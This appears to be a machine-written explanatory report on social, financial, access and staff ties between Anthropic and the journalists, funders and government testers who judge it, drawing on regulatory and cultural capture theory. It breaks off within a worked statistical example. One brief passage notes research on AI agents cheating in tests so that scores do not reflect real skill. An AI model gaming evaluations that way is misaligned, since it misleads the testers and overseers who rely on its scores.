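# Social ties, press access and staff moves between safety-focused AI labs and the people who judge them

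## The labs, their judges and four kinds of tie

Journalists, policy analysts and government testers judge the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, and some of them share friends, funders or former employers with the people they judge. People ask whether these ties make the judgements more lenient, especially for safety-focused labs. In the industry, "lab" means an AI developer, and a safety-focused lab is one whose public identity is based on reducing the dangers of AI.

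In 2026 "safety-focused lab" chiefly means Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) described it as the company with a safety-conscious view of AI development. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments to "pace the frontier" in September 2026. Anthropic also sells the technology it warns about, so people can take its warnings as candour or as advertising. After one such warning, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the former British minister Darren Jones wrote that the debate ranged from the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype" ahead of a stock-market flotation.

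### Why outsiders take so much on trust

Hardly anyone outside a company can run a model it has not released. When Anthropic announced Mythos, a model able to find security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, it let only selected users test it. British ministers then wrote an open letter to business leaders about the danger. According to Wiggin's *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses*, a law firm's account of the letter, the ministers relied on government testers, who had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Business leaders without access to Mythos could not repeat the test if they doubted the finding.

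Those testers work for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body in Britain's science and technology ministry. It grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced it that November as the AI Safety Institute, a name it kept until February 2025. The institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release, but has no legal power to make labs provide them.

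Its American counterpart has had three names. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 NIST (2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI", so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the older abbreviation is handier. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) uses internal NASA documents to describe the order's effects on the space agency. The center's duties, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified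 tests for dangers such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons.

In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke compared AI testing with car testing. The American road-safety regulator crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. AI companies' cooperation, by contrast, is voluntary. They agreed under Biden to share details of their models, and in September 2026 Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" without his administration saying how it would monitor the result. By then CAISI, which has a budget of $10 million a year, had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. So even when officials have examined a system, the public may not learn what they found.

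Testers with access to a model still have to check their benchmarks, the standard sets of scored tasks they rely on, because a benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists this checking among the staff's jobs. CAISI has also published research on cheating in tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), where a high score may not reflect the skill being tested. A reporter with a press release and an afternoon to work is in a much weaker position than the testers and has to decide whom to believe.

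### The movement and its largest funder

Many of the people who worried early about advanced AI came to the subject through effective altruism (EA), a loose movement whose members use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then do it. Members of two charities, including Giving What We Can, coined the term in 2012, according to that charity's *What is effective altruism?* An introduction with the same title on the movement's own forum credits EA with helping to create AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend.

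The foundation Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its founding donors are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped them give away more than $4 billion and has supported AI safety since 2015. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments in this area of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on course for 2026. It now has other donors, who gave over $200 million across all its causes in 2025 according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, but Tuna and Moskovitz remain its main source of money.

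### Four kinds of tie

In this report, a tie is any social, financial, access or employment link between a lab and someone who reports on it, advises on it or tests it. The loosest kind is a shared community. An analyst and a lab researcher may have gone to the same meetings for years and may have the same friends. If the analyst knows the researcher is sincere, the analyst will find it easy to believe the lab's announcements, even though a sincere employee can be wrong and one employee's sincerity doesn't guarantee the company's.

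Philanthropic money is usually an indirect link, because it doesn't come from the lab itself. Coefficient Giving, for instance, is one of several backers of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to work in established newsrooms. Tani reports that these reporters have complete editorial independence. The worry is that someone whose salary depends on a funder with a settled view of AI risk may adopt that view and come to think well of the lab that seems to share it.

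Exclusive access includes interviews, office visits and early looks at a model. Journalism that depends on it is called access journalism, and its weakness is that the subject can withhold access next time, so a reporter may soften criticism to keep it. A reporter may also come to like the people at a lab after spending a day with them, especially if they are intelligent and explain themselves well. Government testers need access even more than reporters do, because they can't test a model without it.

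The last kind of tie is the movement of staff between companies and government, the "revolving door". Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records that he had taken numerous decisions in office affecting the AI sector. Officials who hope for such a post have a reason to stay on good terms with a future employer, and those who have come from a lab may trust former colleagues out of habit. Staff have moved between government and other labs too. In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute's own list of its leaders included people who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

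One person's career can involve several of these. The same list named Geoffrey Irving as the institute's chief scientist. Coefficient Giving has since approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for a new research organisation that Irving leads. The grant is a documented link between a government tester and a funder, but by itself it is not evidence of how Irving judged any company's model.

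### Deference, agreement and earned trust

Critics accuse people with ties to a lab of deference, which means judging the lab more gently than the evidence warrants or checking its claims less than a rival's. Suppose two companies each announce that their new model refuses to help with biological weapons. A reporter asks one for its test results but prints the other's statement without checking it. By treating the claims differently, the reporter defers to the second company, even if both statements turn out to be true.

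People can agree with a lab without deferring to it. A policy analyst who thought in 2014 that advanced AI might be dangerous, and who in 2026 supports Anthropic's call for slower development, may owe the company nothing. The analyst might well have made friends at Anthropic because of the opinion, rather than formed the opinion because of the friends. Forming ties with people who already share one's views is called selection. Counting favorable articles by people with friends at a lab cannot, alone, distinguish selection from deference.

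Relying on a source that has proved reliable is not deference either. If a lab has repeatedly published unflattering test results, and outsiders who checked them found them accurate, a reader has grounds for checking the next results less closely. That trust should fall if the lab's record worsens. A lab may also have earned trust in its test results without having earned trust in its motives for backing a bill.

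### Regulatory capture and cultural capture

The older literature on these problems concerns regulators, and its central term is regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define the term more strictly than everyday use does (The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes the definition in full). They require that regulation move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry cause this through its own intent and action. A single bad decision doesn't qualify, nor does a policy that happens to please an industry that did nothing to obtain it.

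Each part of the definition is hard to establish, especially the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the statutes a legislature has passed as one measure of it. Statutes help less with AI models because so much of the testing is done under voluntary agreements.

Carpenter and Moss also warn against diagnosing capture too quickly. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railway commission, because the commission would grow more sympathetic to the railways as it aged. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction by someone with a stake in the matter, and no evidence about what the commission did.

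In the traditional theory, money and jobs drive capture. The law professor James Kwak wanted to use American banking to explain how an industry might get the same result without either. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, begins with Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the main regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which put them under the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had placed its card business, instead of California's. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. Kwak alleges no bribe, and grants that an honest official could have believed that sparing banks fifty different sets of state rules would make credit cheaper. He asks why officials who could choose between plausible views so often settled on the one the banks held.

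Kwak's answer is cultural capture, which works through shared and mostly unspoken understandings of the world. The first of the three mechanisms he describes is identity, the tendency to favour people we see as members of our own group. In experiments that sort strangers into groups at random or by some trivial trait, participants give more money to their own group and trust it more. Kwak argues that the revolving door made regulators and bankers into much the same people at different points in their careers. He recounts a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by a team setting up a new consumer-protection agency. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the team, but the person worked for the bank's existing regulator and replied, "No, I'm one of you."

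Status, the second mechanism, leads people to adopt the ideas of those they look up to, even when their prestige is irrelevant to the question. In one experiment, organisers called some players "stars", supposedly for their results in a trivia quiz but in effect at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and by the 1990s they also had the support of Nobel-winning economists. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model had to choose between an old rule that everybody knew was crude and a new one backed by famous people.

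The third mechanism is relationships. It is harder to act against someone whose good opinion you want and whom you will meet again. Kwak's best example is the blogger Steve Waldman, who attended a briefing at the US Treasury in 2009 where guests received nothing of value but cookies. Waldman wrote afterwards that he had been "corrupted, a little", because he left feeling flattered, grateful and more sympathetic to the officials.

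Kwak expects these pressures to matter most where regulators and industry people resemble and know one another, where the industry has high standing and a social purpose that officials can share, and where the issues are so technical that it is hard to tell who gains from a policy. They should also matter more when the law rules out cruder methods of influence. They last because an official who identifies with an industry may not know where the preference came from, while one who sides with it for money would take a better offer from its opponents.

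The theory's weak point is that cultural capture is hard to prove. Kwak acknowledges a plausible rival account of the banking case, that the arguments for free financial markets genuinely persuaded officials, and says that in most cases nobody will be able to show that cultural capture decided the outcome. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled that the hard part of the work had been distinguishing cultural capture from plain ideology. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, again conceded that it is difficult to identify in data.

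Waldman's cookies suggest that Kwak's mechanisms do not depend on holding public office, so they could affect a journalist or a think-tank analyst as well as a government tester. But the banking case applies only partly to AI. Bank regulators rarely took the job to protect consumers, so they had little sense of purpose of their own to set against the banks' view. Kwak contrasts them with Environmental Protection Agency staff, who tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment and expect themselves to act on them. Someone who becomes an AI tester out of fear of the technology has a similar sense of purpose, and a safety-focused lab professes the same purpose as the tester. The tester may therefore feel at home with the lab's staff, but may also hold the lab to its word more strictly than others would.

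## What critics and defenders say the ties do

Critics of the ties between AI labs and the people who judge them disagree about what the ties do. Technology investors and Trump administration officials say they lead to too much regulation, while progressive watchdogs say they lead to too little. Some members of the AI safety community complain that they and their friends go easy on Anthropic. Defenders reply that people with the same worry were always going to know one another, and that many of them criticise Anthropic anyway.

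### A network that wants regulation

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who leads its policy work. Clark had just published a talk calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Clark wanted companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's fears. Sacks took the talk as lobbying and blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

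The economic argument behind this goes back to a 1971 paper by the economist George Stigler. A safety report or a licence costs about the same for any company, so one with billions in revenue can easily absorb an expense that might bankrupt a start-up. An established company can therefore gain from a burdensome rule if the rule hurts its competitors more. Wei, Ezell and colleagues noted in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) that most people who accuse AI companies of capture have this version in mind.

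Sacks and his allies believe that others are helping Anthropic. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that week of an "AI safety industrial complex" and accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country", as Nolan reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025). By November, according to Roytburg (2025), Sacks was blaming the public's distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruists. The Washington Examiner made a similar charge about the press in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, saying that the donors behind the Tarbell fellowships were paying to "insert reporters in major newsrooms". Others pointed to Congress, where the Horizon Institute for Public Service, backed by Open Philanthropy, had funded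 fellows in Democratic senators' offices, as Tani recounts.

Critics argue that donors who fear AI pay for reporters and congressional staff, who spread that fear, and that legislators respond with rules. In this account, Anthropic gets on well with the donors and is big enough to comply with the rules, so it ends up with fewer competitors. This could happen without anyone taking a bribe or saying anything they don't believe.

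Sacks also criticized staff moves in March 2026, when a clip resurfaced of a 2024 interview with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen had said that Biden officials told technology executives to expect "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government". Sacks wrote that this was true, and that the Biden administration's AI staff had gone straight to Anthropic afterwards. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative outlet, reported nearly 60 million views for the post. Two days before Sacks's post, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a dispute over the company's limits on military use.

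Sacks gave a more careful version of his case on the *All-In* podcast later that month. He said that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which developers would need Washington's approval to release new models, and chip makers would need it to sell AI chips anywhere in the world. He allowed that the company's reasons might be ideological, but said such a system "creates moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome" (quoted in MRC Free Speech America, 2026). With this concession, he no longer has to prove that Anthropic's fears are fake, but his argument depends more on what the rules would do. A rule that protects large companies may still be worth having if it prevents a catastrophe, in which case it would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

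Sacks had left government by August 2026 but was still discussing the subject. A fellow investor, Gavin Baker, said on the podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks called this hubristic and repeated the charge of capture, according to Fortune (2026). The remark is weak evidence about Anthropic's strategy because Baker heard it secondhand from people he did not name.

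The law at the centre of the October dispute does not fit well with the theory that Anthropic supports regulation to hold back smaller competitors. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers and makes AI companies publish their safety protocols, but the publishing requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had withheld its support until the bill exempted all but the biggest labs. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it publicly, while OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Clark said that Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard and had turned to California because Congress was slow.

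Any advantage SB 53 gives Anthropic is therefore over other large companies. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic had been publishing a safety policy since 2023. The advantage seems real but modest, and it doesn't put start-ups at a disadvantage. Under a licensing system like the one Sacks described in March, small developers would need approval too, unless the rule exempted them.

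Both sides of the dispute had a financial interest in it. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog, says that Sacks's White House decisions affected hundreds of companies he had ties to. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder who defended Anthropic that October as "one of the good guys", is a partner in a venture capital firm that has invested in it. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture because they come from companies that would gain from fewer rules. They cite research on Boston, where talk of capture helped make the deregulation of rides for hire look legitimate. These interests don't show whether a licence would keep start-ups out, which depends on the licence itself.

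### The safety brand as an asset

Progressive critics think Anthropic behaves like any other large company but has better publicity. Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) says the company presents itself as the ethical alternative to its competitors and "is anything but". On this view, former officials are useful to AI labs for the same reasons they are useful to weapons makers. They know how agencies award contracts and have worked with the people who award them. The watchdog's examples include Joel Meyer, who held senior posts at the Department of Homeland Security, set up its first AI task force, and now leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies.

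The same newsletter details Anthropic's political spending. The company spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $2.22 million. It paid outside lobbyists $1.54 million, some of it to a firm with links to Trump. In May it gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association, while attorneys general from both parties were acting against AI companies over harm to users. Both labs lobbied for faster data centre permits. These figures fit poorly with Sacks's picture of Anthropic as an ally of the Democrats, as does the watchdog's count of senior Biden officials in the industry, in which more went to OpenAI (22) than to Anthropic (14).

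The whole industry hires and lobbies, but critics say Anthropic's reputation for safety gives it an extra advantage. 404 Media, which is itself critical of Sacks, wrote that many of the industry's loudest critics would agree with him that warnings like Clark's are self-serving because they make the company seem more valuable. It said some would also agree that companies use these warnings to shape regulation in their favor. It added that the argument would be more compelling from someone who had not gone to work for the president.

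The best support for this view in the interviews by Wei and colleagues concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for adding safeguards as its models become more capable. Interviewees worried that announcing such policies sets the agenda for regulation. Officials writing rules for an unfamiliar technology may well start from the only detailed document available, in which case the company has in effect drafted the law that will govern it. Wei and colleagues add that this isn't always harmful, since a voluntary policy may be a good one. Either side could cite SB 53, which requires companies to publish safety protocols, as Anthropic was already doing. Readers will see that as sensible or suspicious depending on what they already think of Anthropic.

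In its newsletter, the watchdog documents who moved and what each company spent, and infers influence from this. But it does not identify a decision about Anthropic that would have gone the other way had the company hired different people.

### Friends who keep quiet

Some people inside the safety community complain that criticism of Anthropic goes unsaid. Many of those best able to criticise the company have friends there, might like to work there, or need grants from people who own its shares. Those grants are about to matter more. Anthropic's employees say they will give away billions, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports, and Coefficient Giving now runs funds open to outside donors, including one for AI safety. An organisation that tests Anthropic's models, or argues for legal limits on the company, could soon depend on Anthropic's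 success for much of its budget.

A researcher who expects to apply for a grant next year may soften a report this year even if no donor has threatened them, and without knowing whether any donor would have minded. When a drug company pays the institute that tests its drugs, people worry even if the drugs work and the scientists are honest, because the institute could lose money by reporting an unfavorable result. The safety community's critics ask it to apply the same standard to itself.

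In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (May 2026), the charity founder abrahamrowe compares the mood within effective altruism to the months before the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors. At that time, abrahamrowe recalls, almost anyone who sounded like an effective altruist could get funding. The post calls Anthropic a legitimate company, unlike FTX, and does not accuse it of fraud. But abrahamrowe complains that high salaries and nearness to power now pull people away from harder and more useful work, and that many acquaintances spend more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good.

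In the replies, NickLaing complained that people in the movement give no weight to conflicts of interest and tell anyone who raises one to argue the point itself. The example was a change to Anthropic's safety plan, which NickLaing thought had replaced clear red lines with something vague. Holden Karnofsky had defended the change, and NickLaing found the defence less convincing than Karnofsky's usual work. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

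Another commenter, Ben_West, knew of few real cases of corruption. The safety people who went on to build more capable models seemed to Ben_West to have been comfortable with that work from the start, which is selection again. A third, calebp, replied that clever people whose views had shifted for bad reasons would still defend themselves thoughtfully, so anyone who waited for a blatant case would miss most of the corruption. That is a fair point, but if the corrupted and the sincere argue equally well, their accusers can't tell them apart by listening to them either. The accusers would have to compare what the same people said about Anthropic before and after they had something to gain from it.

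The discussion is also some evidence against the claim that friendship silences criticism. The post reached a score of 414, and one reply called Anthropic far worse than FTX because of the danger its work poses to the whole world. Some of the company's fiercest opponents belong to the movement that supposedly protects it. But the thread includes only people who chose to comment, so it can't show how many grant-seekers kept their criticism to themselves.

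### What defenders say

Defenders mostly accept that the ties exist but deny that they do much harm. They point out that few people understand advanced AI and that most of them have worked with one another. An executive at an American advocacy group, who compared AI to the young nuclear energy industry of the 1950s, told Wei and colleagues that AI policy has few credible leaders who are unconnected to the industry and would not seek work in it after a spell in government. The executive was warning about the revolving door, but the remark also implies that a government that refused to employ anyone with ties would struggle to find people able to test a model. Similarly, when Tani sought an outside opinion on the Tarbell fellowships, a leading expert on the ethics of nonprofit journalism declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

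The shortage of independent experts explains the ties but doesn't make them harmless. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, and that the dominant technology companies supplying the expertise have their own interests. Drawing on work by Thomas Metcalf, it names fast innovation, the industry's advantage in information and the concentration of resources as reasons to expect capture in AI. On this account, defenders are excusing the ties by citing a shortage that is itself the problem.

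Defenders have a stronger argument from the dates. According to Transformer, Open Philanthropy was paying for AI safety work before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so it can't have learned its concern from Anthropic. This rules out the idea that the company created its sympathisers. But sympathisers who reached their views honestly may still check Anthropic's claims less carefully than they check OpenAI's.

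In journalism, the main defence is a firewall between funders and coverage. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Tani that the centre never directs its fellows' assignments or angles. Naina Bajekal, a former executive editor of *Time* who now speaks for Coefficient Giving, said the foundation is not involved in coverage decisions. Tani found that fellows had written critically about both OpenAI and Anthropic. A firewall can stop a donor from ordering or killing a story, but it doesn't affect who applies for a fellowship or whom the programme accepts. A donor who wanted more reporters worried about AI could therefore get them through the fellowship without interfering in any story.

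Anthropic answered Sacks a week after his post with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). In it, Amodei agreed warmly with Vice President JD Vance about maximising AI's benefits and minimising its harms, and wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be a matter of "policy over politics" (quoted in Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025). He recalled praising Trump's plan for AI and joining a White House pledge on healthcare. On the revolving door, he said that Anthropic hires people from both parties for their expertise and integrity, according to The Decoder. His reply answers the charge of partisanship better than the charge of self-interest, since a company can recruit from both parties and still want rules that suit it.

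Anthropic can also point to its conflicts with the Trump administration. It opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the administration supported, and Trump ordered the federal government to stop using its products after it refused to drop its limits on military use. These conflicts are evidence against the claim that Anthropic has captured Washington. They are weaker evidence about its influence in California, where it got a bill it liked.

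### What experts told Wei and colleagues

Most of the argument so far has come from people with a side to defend. Wei and colleagues tried a more systematic approach, holding 17 interviews, one of them with a group, about industry influence on American AI policy in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a serving congressional staffer and a former one, along with academics, think-tank staff and grantmakers, some of them in Europe. None was then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. After some open questions, the interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

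| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby officials and meet them privately |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies influence researchers, who influence officials |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts or release flattering ones |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials favour the views of people with prestige |
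| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence journalists or news outlets |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Companies give to campaigns, officials or their staff |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Companies delay or disrupt the making of rules |
| Information overload | 1 | Companies send officials more than they can assess |

The counts reflect opinions about importance from a small, non-random sample. Within those limits, they don't support Sacks. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would weaken regulation or prevent it. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One, a think-tank economist, said that worrying about legal barriers to entry made no sense when training a single model could cost a billion dollars. The other, a think-tank executive, thought that AI developers weren't yet selling enough to make it worth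 shutting out competitors, though that reason no longer holds.

When asked about cultural capture, no interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way that Kwak says bank regulators identified with bankers. The group loyalties they mentioned were to a party or, in Europe, to a country. They mentioned status more often, but in their examples it mostly helped people who play down the danger. Company executives told officials that the engineers who build AI understand it and aren't afraid of it, and dismissed outside experts as out of date. One interviewee said some politicians simply want to be near "the cool tech CEO". A lab that frightens people about AI could use prestige in the same way, though the published account gives no example of this.

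These interviews took place when the British testing institute was only a few months old. None of the interviewees worked for such a body, so the interviews can't show whether testers later came to identify with the labs they test. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy reflected capture at the time, and Wei and colleagues warn against declaring capture while the rules are still under debate.

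The largest study since then is *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (June 2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and identified 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common were efforts to shape public debate and the evasion or contentious reading of existing laws. One of the most frequent arguments used to justify capture was that regulation stifles innovation, which Sacks also argues. Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but they say their study describes mechanisms and does not measure how much capture occurs. Their count also depends largely on what Reuters reported, so it would include a private dinner between a lab and a regulator only if a journalist found out about it.

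Birhane and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 1,000 news articles about AI, in which companies were by far the most quoted and no civil society source was among the top 25. Another study they cite found that the *New York Times* drew 67% of its quotations from technology companies and 6% from civil society. They take this as evidence that the press repeats the industry's claims with little scrutiny. But a reporter can quote a company in a harsh story, so the share of quotations is a weak measure of deference. Birhane and colleagues also place Anthropic in the same category as OpenAI, xAI and Meta, which leaves open whether the press defers more to labs with a reputation for safety.

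### Where the views part

Critics and defenders could agree on who has worked where and still disagree about whether the opinions or the ties came first. Sacks assumes that money produces opinions when he links donors, fellows and reporters, while defenders say that shared opinions led to the grants and friendships. The former congressional staffer in the interviews said that companies can support people who already sincerely share their beliefs, so they don't have to pay anyone to change their mind. If labs or donors do this, officials hear one side of the argument more often than they otherwise would, even though no individual has deferred to anybody. Showing that a person's views came before the tie would clear that person of deference, but it wouldn't rule out this effect on what officials hear.

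Among the critics, Sacks's allies focus on who pays reporters' salaries, while Birhane and colleagues focus on whom reporters quote. Neither complaint is quite about access. The interviewees who talked about the media mentioned sponsored articles, jointly hosted events, friendships and prestige, and two of them said news outlets can be "super anti-tech". If reporters do repeat Anthropic's announcements uncritically, they may be protecting their access to interviews, or they may lack time and expertise.

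The sharpest contradiction is over job prospects. Sacks and the Revolving Door Project both look at officials who moved from the Biden administration to Anthropic, but they expect opposite results. Sacks thinks these officials worked for heavy regulation and then joined the company that wanted it. The Revolving Door Project thinks AI companies hire such people to get light regulation and government contracts. They can't both be right about a given decision, so it would help to know what each official decided and what the future employer wanted at the time.

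The interviewees also disagreed about the revolving door. Two said it was not yet a major issue in AI, while another expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Two brought up Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry, who joined the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from European rules that would benefit the company. He did this after leaving office, whereas the worry about officials is that they will argue for a future employer's interests while still in office.

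Mistral is not a safety-focused lab, and the Revolving Door Project would say its example shows that ties work the same way at every company. Sacks and the safety community's own critics both think Anthropic gets something more from people who share its beliefs. In one story from the interviews, an AI ethics researcher at an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing asked a small group, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share had. Evidently, labs with no special reputation for safety also have close ties to the people who judge them, and some of those people remain critical. If a shared fear of AI gives Anthropic a further advantage, comparing people who are equally close to the company but differ in whether they share that fear should reveal it.

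## How to tell deference from agreement

Suppose a reporter with friends at Anthropic writes a favorable article about the company. The friendships may have made the reporter gentler, or the reporter may have examined Anthropic closely and liked what they found. We can't tell which by comparing the article with the one the same reporter would have written without those friends, because that article doesn't exist. People who study regulators, drug research and film reviews face the same problem, and some have found partial solutions.

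### The standard for proving capture

Carpenter and Moss set the most demanding test. They ask anyone who alleges capture to state what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it. The statement of the public interest has to be open to refutation. A critic who defines the public interest as whatever Anthropic opposes hasn't made a real argument, because no evidence could count against it.

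Few accusations would pass this test. Carpenter and Moss think the American case that comes closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a now abolished agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market. In 1975 a Justice Department lawyer told a Senate hearing that the problem was how the board used its wide discretion, and that regulators generally used theirs to favour the companies they oversaw. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss find it hard to prove that the airlines themselves helped shift the policy.

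Accusers often offer a motive when they lack evidence of action. Carpenter and Moss answer with a line from the novelist P. D. James: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive." Nor do they accept benefit alone as proof. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they had met it. He presumed that they liked the rule because the cost of meeting it kept newcomers out. But American rules are hard to change, and this one might also have had broad public support. Carpenter observes in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), his chapter in the same book, that an industry and the public may want the same thing, and that few studies of capture have ruled out such explanations.

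California's SB 53 would be a fair test case. Anthropic publicly supported the bill, and the law plausibly gives the company a modest advantage. A critic would still have to describe the law California needed and show that Anthropic's efforts produced a worse one.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real capture, but they think this is less dangerous than the current habit of finding capture everywhere. They apply the same standard to cultural capture, counting a change in the intellectual climate only if it harmed the public and firms deliberately caused it. An official who absorbs a lab's outlook over years of pleasant meetings, without the lab planning it, is therefore not captured in their sense. That official may still defer to the lab by checking its claims less carefully than a rival lab's. Deference doesn't require anyone to intend it, so it needs a different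 test.

### Three explanations and what they predict

A favourable judgement by someone with a tie to a lab has three main explanations. The tie may have influenced them, they may already have held the same views (selection), or the lab may have earned their trust. Each explanation would show up differently in their judgements when the tie begins, when it ends and when they assess a rival lab.

| Explanation | When the tie begins | When the tie ends | When the person judges a rival |
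|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Criticism of the lab eases | Criticism returns, perhaps slowly | The rival gets harsher treatment for the same conduct |
| Selection | Little changes, because earlier work was already friendly | Little changes | A rival that acts on the same beliefs gets the same sympathy |
| Warranted trust | Criticism eases only if the tie brings real information | Trust lasts as long as the lab's record does | A rival with as good a record gets as much trust |

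Real cases will be messier than the table. Someone who hopes for a job at a lab may go easy on it for a year before applying, so the influence comes before the tie. A reporter who spends a week inside a lab may learn that its safety staff really can delay a release. The reporter's coverage would then become kinder for a good reason, just when influence would also have made it kinder. Readers can tell the two apart by checking later whether the kinder claims were true, and whether the reporter trusted the lab less after it gave them reason to.

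Criticism that follows the end of a tie can also mislead. People often leave a company because they have fallen out with it, so sudden harsh criticism from a former employee may mean either that the job had kept them quiet or that they had changed their mind. If the criticism began before they left, a change of mind probably led them to leave.

The most useful of these tests is to compare how a person treats two labs that have done similar things. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each weaken a safety commitment in the same month, and an analyst attacks OpenAI but excuses Anthropic. The analyst can't defend this by citing a belief in safety commitments that they share with Anthropic, because by that standard both companies did wrong. A better record at Anthropic could still justify some of the difference, but the analyst should be able to say what that record is.

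### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Researchers collect 400 news stories, 100 for each combination of reporter and company, and count how many are critical.

| | Stories on the lab | Stories on its rival | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied reporters | 30% critical | 50% critical | −20 |
| Untied reporters | 45% critical | 50% critical | −5 |

It would be wrong to blame the ties for the whole 20-point gap. Untied reporters are also 5 points gentler on the lab than on its rival, possibly because the lab behaves a little better. Subtracting their gap gives what statisticians call a difference in differences:

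(30 − 50) − (45 − 50) = −15 points.

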